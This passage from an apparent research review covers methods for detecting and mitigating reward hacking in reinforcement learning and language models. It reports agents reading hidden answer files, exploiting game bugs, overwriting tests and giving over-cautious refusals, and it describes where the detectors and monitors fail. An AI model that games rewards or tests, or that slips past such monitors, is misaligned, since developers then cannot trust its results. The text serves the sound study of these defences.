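Liu and colleagues agree that correlation with the proxy is a reasonable assumption, but they criticize ORPO's protection against the worst case as weak. Their method considers every true reward with correlation r to the proxy, finds the one that is worst for the current policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under it. With the rewards standardized and g as the policy's average proxy reward, the worst true reward has the value

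r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This differs from Theorem 5.1 mainly in subtracting g² from the divergence. Raising the proxy requires some distance between the two policies, and Liu and colleagues penalize only the rest. In the earlier example, with r at 0.8, g at 0.4 and χ² at 0.25, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.14, compared with 0.125 under Theorem 5.1.

They report that their policies had better worst-case reward than ORPO's in every environment they tried, and higher average reward with less variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since their method optimizes worst-case reward directly. The average-reward results are stronger evidence that the method is useful.

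A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The designer can then see which weights would make the policy look worst. In traffic, for instance, a large weight on waiting time would alert the designer to the stopped car. However, the designer still has to choose r, and the guarantee applies only to policies that visit only states the baseline visits.

### When no weight gives the right ranking

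Even a designer who knew the true reward might find no suitable penalty weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether a penalty could pick out the best of three policies: a frozen baseline policy trained where the hack was impossible, a hacking policy trained on the faulty reward, and an "Oracle" policy trained on the true reward.

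Let J be a policy's return under the faulty reward and D its distance from the frozen policy, with subscripts F, O and H for frozen, Oracle and hacking. The penalized objective ranks the Oracle above the frozen policy if

λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O

When the hacking policy is further from the baseline than the Oracle is, the objective ranks the Oracle above it if

λ > (J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O)

In an invented example, the frozen policy has a return of 10, the Oracle 14 and the hacking policy 30, and the Oracle's distance from the baseline is 1. The Oracle beats the frozen policy only if the weight is below 4. If the hacking policy's distance is 6, the weight must also be above 3.2, so only weights between 3.2 and 4 work. If its distance is 2, the weight must be above 16, so no weight works. If the hacking policy is closer to the baseline than the Oracle and earns more of the faulty reward, it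 beats the Oracle at every weight.

Opryshko and colleagues ran this test in four small grid worlds with ten seeds each. They turned the trained networks into two kinds of policy. A softmax policy chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value, while an ε-greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value but acts at random 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of seeds for which at least one weight ranked the Oracle first.

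| Environment | The hack | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | ε-greedy, √χ² | ε-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Pressing a cell that pays an unearned bonus | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | Reaching a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
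| Rocks and Diamonds | Pressing a switch that makes worthless rocks pay more than diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no seed had a suitable weight. A weight that works for one seed may not work for the others, so a designer's chances would be lower than these percentages.

The test is limited because it ranks three finished policies and does not train any policy with the penalty. Penalized training could find a fourth policy that beats the frozen one without matching the Oracle. Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic results fit this pattern, with penalized training reaching a true reward of −10.24, between the baseline's −12.26 and the −2.65 from training on the true reward. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a penalty can often improve on the baseline but may rule out the best policy when that policy behaves very differently from the baseline.

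The environment's design also affects the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues' sprinkler was fairly hard to find, whereas random exploration quickly finds the hacks in Opryshko and colleagues' grid worlds. How randomly the policies act matters too, as the large differences between softmax and ε-greedy policies show.

### Filtering experience instead of penalizing distance

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which needs no baseline policy. MCVL checks the experience from which a policy learns. It works with algorithms that store transitions (each a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and train on them.

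1. Before the main training, fit one network to predict rewards and another to predict future returns, using data that contain no hacking.
2. When a new transition has a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, make two copies of the learner.
3. Train one copy with the new transition and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
4. Estimate the return of both resulting policies with the current prediction networks.
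5. Store the transition only if including it does not lower the estimate.

In Box Moving, for example, the designers want the box to move up. A transition with the unearned bonus leads one copy to push the box down repeatedly to collect more of it. The prediction networks have learned to give higher scores to moving the box up, so they give this copy a lower score and the method discards the transition. If the networks' estimates are always within ε of the true return, including an accepted transition makes the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than leaving it out.

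MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. The policy could move far from its starting behaviour because the method never penalizes distance. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

Needing hack-free data is a serious limitation. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in versions of the environment without the exploit, so someone had to know what the exploit was. In the robot tasks, data from a randomly acting policy was enough, because random movements were unlikely to trigger the hack. Without any hack-free data, the learner in Box Moving hacked as much as it would have without MCVL.

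Much of the benefit may come from the clean data alone. When the researchers removed the check and trained the policy with a frozen reward model fitted to those data, it matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. The check was needed where the reward model contained errors, as in Absent Supervisor. The check would not help if the networks had already learned to assign high value to the hack. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the boat circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing. A reward model that had learned the value of the bonuses would give this behavior a high reward.

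### Correcting the proxy

Penalties and filters leave the faulty proxy reward in place. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) try to correct it. They train a policy on the proxy, collect rollouts from it and from a baseline, and ask which rollout in each pair is better. They then train a network to learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeat the process with the corrected reward.

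The method uses the baseline as a contrast and does not keep the final policy close to it. If the proxy ranks a car stopped on the ramp above ordinary merging but a person prefers the merging, the correction could raise the reward for merging or lower it for stopping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because they assume proxies usually go wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too much. Where the proxy already agrees with the person, they keep the correction close to zero. They relax both of these preferences in later rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

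On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a formula instead of people. It picked the better rollout with a probability that depended on the difference in return, so it was right 88% of the time when the difference was 2. Real reviewers might be less reliable when judging something as long and complicated as a simulated pandemic. They can also correct only the faults they see, so a hack that rarely appears in the sampled rollouts may stay in the reward.

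## Baseline comparison for language models trained by reinforcement learning

A developer who trains a chat model by reinforcement learning already has a baseline to compare it with, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The developer makes this baseline by training a model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then trains a copy of the baseline to get higher scores from a reward model, and these scores are the proxy reward. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model was trained on people's choices between responses.

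### How far people have verified the fine-tuned model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the example responses are usually curated demonstrations from expert annotators. People have therefore approved the demonstrations, but the baseline is a model trained only to imitate them, and Miao and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

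The link to human approval is weaker still in Miao and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned their models on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so the responses were written by another language model. When asked how people discovered that the Earth is round, one of the fine-tuned models answered that the ancient Greeks knew the Earth was a sphere but believed its land was flat. Miao and colleagues say this answer misrepresents historical beliefs.

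The main reason to trust a fine-tuned model as a baseline is that it has not yet been optimized against the reward model, so it has had no opportunity to learn the reward model's weaknesses. Its behaviour may still be unacceptable. Comparing against it can show what reinforcement learning changed, but can't reveal faults that the model learned by imitation and kept.

### When action and occupancy distances coincide

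For a chat model that answers one prompt at a time, comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures give the same result. Treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. The occupancy measure is then

μ_π(x, y) = p(x) × π(y | x)

where p(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x. This doesn't depend on the policy, so it cancels when the designer divides one policy's occupancy by the other's:

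μ_π(x, y) / μ_base(x, y) = π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

The KL and chi-squared divergences both compare policies through this ratio, so each has the same value whether it is computed between occupancy measures or computed between response distributions and averaged over prompts.

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A difference of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A designer who averaged the divergences over tokens instead of adding them would miss this accumulation.

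Laidlaw and colleagues tested their chi-squared penalty on a small language model in this setting. The baseline had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward by 7.21 points to 9.16, while training with the penalty raised it by only 0.57 points to 16.94. Their guarantee for correlated proxies also applies here, with the distance between responses replacing the distance between occupancy measures.

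The two distances can differ when a model acts repeatedly and its earlier actions affect what it encounters later. A coding agent, for example, runs commands, reads the output and edits files. If a new policy is slightly more likely than the baseline to overwrite the test that checks its work, the difference can be tiny at each step but large over a long run. Another policy could word its comments very differently from the baseline at every step but still produce working code and leave the test unchanged.

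Summing the differences at each step captures how they accumulate, but the total includes every harmless difference in wording between the complete transcripts. An occupancy comparison would be more useful if its description of the state left out the wording and recorded, for instance, which files had changed. The positions and speeds of the cars were an obvious way to describe the state in traffic, but listing everything that matters is much harder for an agent that can use many tools.

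### Learning which differences matter to people

Harmless rewording is a problem in chat too, because a token-level KL penalty penalizes any change in word choice, even one people wouldn't care about. Miao and colleagues instead compare responses using the internal representations of InfoRM, a reward model they designed to discard information irrelevant to human preferences.

An ordinary reward model learns from pairs in which people chose response w over response l. Training maximizes log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the model's score for a response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This objective doesn't discourage the model from using accidental features of the training data, such as response length.

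InfoRM adds an information bottleneck, a restriction on how much the network can record about each response. An encoder describes the response by a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ in each of 128 or 256 dimensions. The network then draws a random value from each of these normal distributions, and a small decoder computes the score from the values alone. Training maximizes

log σ(r(w) − r(l)) − β × (C(w) + C(l))

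where C is the cost of the information kept about a response:

C = ½ Σ (mᵢ² + sᵢ² − 1 − log sᵢ²)

This penalty is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response has zero penalty, but its values are pure noise and can't help the decoder. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by β = 0.1, the value that worked best. Keeping the information is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by more than this weighted penalty.

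The bottleneck appears to reduce the preference for length, since policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model. It may not remove the preference completely. If people in the training data chose longer answers more often, length helps predict their choices, and the bottleneck may retain information about length despite the penalty for doing so.

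### Testing for outliers

The encoder's output places each response at a point in what researchers call a latent space. Miao and colleagues use these points to test whether a trained model's responses still look like the baseline's:

1. Generate responses from both models and pass them through the encoder.
2. Calculate the mean c and the covariance matrix V of the baseline's points. The covariance matrix records how much the points vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
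3. For each of the trained model's points z, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (z − c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − c).
4. Flag the response if a baseline response would be at least that far away less than 1% of the time.
5. Report the share of responses flagged, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

Dividing by the covariance makes the distance sensitive to directions in which the baseline hardly varies. If the baseline's standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second.

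The 1% rule comes from the chi-squared distribution, which d² follows if the baseline's points are normally distributed. With 128 dimensions, the average d² for a baseline response is 128 and the cut-off is about 168. A developer can therefore set the cut-off without labelled examples of hacking. But the rule controls only how often the test flags ordinary baseline responses, not how often it flags good new ones.

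Even that control requires a lot of data, because the developer has to estimate the mean and covariance. With 1,000 baseline responses and 128 dimensions, the test would flag about 14% of fresh baseline responses instead of 1%. With 10,000 responses, it would flag about 1.4%. These figures follow from the standard formula for normally distributed data. Miao and colleagues also discard baseline points outside a high-probability region to make the rest closer to normal. This makes the estimated spread too small, so the test flags slightly too many responses. A developer can check the real false-alarm rate by running the test on baseline responses left out of the estimates.

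### What the outlier test found

Miao and colleagues examined Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used prompts from 15 datasets, including general instructions, factual questions and requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacking if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question. One such response answered a question about soil for a cactus and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

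In all four models and 15 datasets, responses labelled as hacking were much farther from the baseline's responses than other responses were. During reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and later rose sharply. When straight-line distance was used instead, the hacking and normal responses overlapped heavily. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers were not reliably cases of hacking.

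These detection results appear as plots, without an AUROC or a measured false-alarm rate, so they can't be compared with the scores for action distances on Polynomaly. GPT-4's labels also cover only three symptoms that researchers already knew about, all of which make a response obviously different from a normal answer. A fluent, confident answer with an invented fact might have none of these symptoms, and the plots don't show whether it would be an outlier.

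GPT-4 also provided the main measure of quality by choosing the better response in each pair. Earlier studies found that its judgements agree well with people's, and Miao and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders to reduce bias. But any fault that GPT-4 fails to detect will be left out of both the hacking labels and the quality comparisons.

The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. The table compares this latent-space penalty with the usual KL penalty for policies trained on InfoRM.

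| Model | Prompts | Latent-space penalty better | Tie | KL penalty better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Helpful | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Helpful | 62.4% | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful | 50.7% | 33.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 51.2% | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| Llama2-7B | Harmless | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| Llama3-8B | Harmless | 32.0% | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless | 33.3% | 39.5% | 27.2% |
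| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 31.6% | 40.9% | 27.5% |

The latent-space penalty has a large advantage on Anthropic's "helpful" prompts, where a policy can probably improve by writing quite differently from the baseline. The advantage is small on Anthropic's "harmless" prompts, which test how a model handles harmful requests and where hacking was more common. On the harmless prompts, InfoRM with only its bottleneck and no penalty also lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, both on Qwen2.5-7B (29.7% to 37.8%) and on Llama3-8B (25.1% to 27.3%).

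Miao and colleagues cite the low MOP of policies trained with the latent-space penalty as further confirmation that the penalty works. This is weak evidence, because the penalty directly reduces the distance that MOP is based on. GPT-4 also labelled fewer of these policies' responses as hacking, which is more convincing.

MOP is more informative when training does not target it. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B on an ordinary reward model. On two sets of prompts, the resulting policy beat both the fully trained policy and one trained with a KL penalty. This stopping rule requires only the baseline's responses and the encoder, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to choose the best moment in their early-stopping test. However, both sets consisted of helpfulness prompts, where hacking was less common.

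Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's latent features, and that the true weights lie within a known distance of the estimated ones. If h is the vector of features, θ the estimated weights and B the squared limit on the distance, the lowest possible reward is

θᵀh − √B × √(hᵀ V⁻¹ h)

When the baseline's mean is zero, the subtracted term is the Mahalanobis distance. Optimizing against the penalty is therefore a form of planning for the worst true reward, as in Liu and colleagues' method. The proof assumes that the responses in the preference data were drawn independently from the baseline. In the experiments, the preference data came from Anthropic and the baseline was trained on ShareGPT, so the theory supports the method only loosely.

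### Reconstructing what reinforcement learning rewarded

The KL penalty and the outlier test both measure how much a model has changed, but not whether the changes are good or bad. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the fine-tuned model as a baseline to identify the changes, and labelled examples to determine which are hacks.

Their method starts from a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If π₀ is the baseline and the penalty has weight β, the best policy is

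π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where R is the reward used in training and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward is therefore proportional to log(π/π₀). The proxy reward leaves a trace in the difference between the two models, and a developer can estimate it without seeing the reward model or the training records.

Beigi and colleagues give a network one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, all to the same prompt, and train it to score the trained model's response highest. The optimal score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the baseline. The discriminator in *Correlated Proxies* estimates the same kind of log ratio for occupancy.

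They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. Each response's score becomes a sum of feature contributions, so a person can work out what a feature represents by reading the responses that activate it most strongly.

The last step needs a small set of known hacks. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues compare its average contribution on these examples with its usual contribution, and flag it if the difference is more than two standard deviations and the feature raises the reward. Suppose a feature for length usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 on the hacked examples. They would flag this feature because the difference is three standard deviations. They would not flag a feature for answering the question if its contribution rose from 1.0 to 1.2 with a standard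 deviation of 0.4, since that is a rise of only half a standard deviation.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of hacking: over-optimization in a synthetic setting, excessive length and over-cautious refusals. The reconstructed reward's correlation with the original was at least 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructed reward performed about as well as the original models, winning 48–52% of comparisons. The flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUROC of 86–91%, compared with 58–79% for a rule that flagged high proxy rewards.

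This is good evidence that comparing a model with its baseline reveals more about hacking than the proxy reward alone. But the detector had examples of each kind of hack it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a new one. The scoring network would still score a new hack as something reinforcement learning had made more common, and a person reading the features might notice it. A hack would also be hard to flag if it appeared in most of the responses used to calculate the usual contributions, because it would look normal.

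### Judging an agent's run without a baseline

Detectors for agents, by contrast, usually judge each run directly. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small classifier on Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. Their "baseline" runs are honest solutions by agents that nobody had asked to hack. The method uses these runs as labelled examples and has no baseline policy.

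An encoder with about 14 million parameters maps each run to a point on a sphere. It learns to place two runs farther apart the more they differ in whether they earned a reward, whether they were hacks, and whether the prompt had told the agent to hack. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of hacking from the point's position. Belenky and colleagues put all runs of the same task in the same data split, so they tested the detector on tasks absent from its training data.

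| Detector | Runs in the test | AUROC | Hacks caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 690 | 94.7% | 83.0% |
| Small classifier | 442 | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 442 | 95.1% | 71.3% |

The smaller test, which leaves out agents that were told to hack but didn't, is the fair comparison. The classifier does slightly better than GPT-5.4 on AUROC and clearly better when false alarms have to be rare. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the classifier costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run. But if only 1% of an agent's runs were hacks, most of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

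The classifier may not do as well elsewhere. Every hack in its data came from an agent told to hack, and a language model then rewrote the agent's messages to hide that instruction. The honest runs were not rewritten. Belenky and colleagues removed the rewritten runs that still referred to the instruction, about a third of them, but the classifier could have learned other traces of the rewriting. GPT-5.4 was not trained on these labels, so it had less chance to exploit such traces. The data also come from only three agent models.

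The classifier relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. A version trained only on the task, the agent's commands and their output had an AUROC of 76.3% and caught 22.8% of hacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Many of the hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, which honest agents also do. A baseline might help, since a designer could compare the files that the baseline and the trained policy open on the same task. But that would require a baseline agent known to solve the task honestly.

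### Environments with checkable hacks

Each of these detectors needs someone or something to decide which behaviour is hacking, and the accuracy figures are only as reliable as those decisions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately place hacks in the environment, and a program records when an agent uses one, so no human or language model has to judge each run.

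The environments are based on 21 text-based games. The agent can play normally, but it also has access to a simulated file system with ordinary files and planted opportunities to cheat. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, one file contains the answer. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, a bug in the code lets the player break the rules by putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

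Roth and colleagues tested 12 language models on five runs per game, and each run consisted of three games in a row. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the agent used a planted hack at least once.

| Planted hack | What the program records | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | The agent reads the file containing the answer | 12.7% |
| Error in the game's code | The agent exploits the error | 34.8% |
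| Opponent's instructions | The agent reads them | 17.5% |
| Opponent's input | The agent adds text to it | 3.8% |

The overall average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one hack did not reliably predict its rate for another. GPT-5.4 exploited the coding errors in 28% of runs but never read a hidden solution, although with so few runs per game, its true rate for hidden solutions could still be about 5%. Testing a detector on only one kind of hack could therefore give a misleading estimate of how well it detects others.

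Other experiments show why long runs matter. In ten-game runs of Wordle, where the agent remembered earlier games, some models took several games to find the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they nearly always used it again. This resembles a policy that has a small probability of leaving the baseline's usual path at each step and never returns. A comparison limited to the first game could miss the hack, while one covering the whole run would have many chances to detect it.

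A program's record is more consistent than GPT-4's labels, but it still depends on a person's definition of hacking. The prompt for Wordle didn't forbid reading other files, so an agent might have opened the answer file out of curiosity. A weak model could trigger a coding error by accident. Roth and colleagues argue that most cases were deliberate, because models repeated the hacks and sometimes acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, but they accept that intent can't always be determined. The program also records only the planted hacks, so the base game must have no other faults for agents to exploit.

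These environments could provide a fair test of baseline comparison for agents. A researcher could run a baseline agent and several trained ones, score each trained agent by its distance from the baseline, and check the scores against the recorded hacks. The detectors in *IR3* and Miao and colleagues' paper predate the environments, and Belenky and colleagues used other data, so none of the three reports such a test.

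### Current practice among developers

Developers commonly use the fine-tuned model as a baseline during training, and Miao and colleagues describe the KL penalty for departing from it as widely adopted. Checks for reward hacking after training appear to judge the model's work directly, without measuring its distance from another policy. For example, Roth and colleagues report that Anthropic has evaluated its Claude models on coding tasks, including impossible ones, using classifiers to measure how often a model hacks and held-out tests to check its code.

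One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model is a poor baseline for a capable agent. If the fine-tuned model can't complete a long coding task, every successful run by the agent will look very different from the model's attempts. An earlier released model would be a closer match, and people would have had more chance to watch it in use. But all 12 models in Roth and colleagues' tests used planted hacks in some of their runs, so a developer who chose one of them as the baseline would be treating some hacking as normal.
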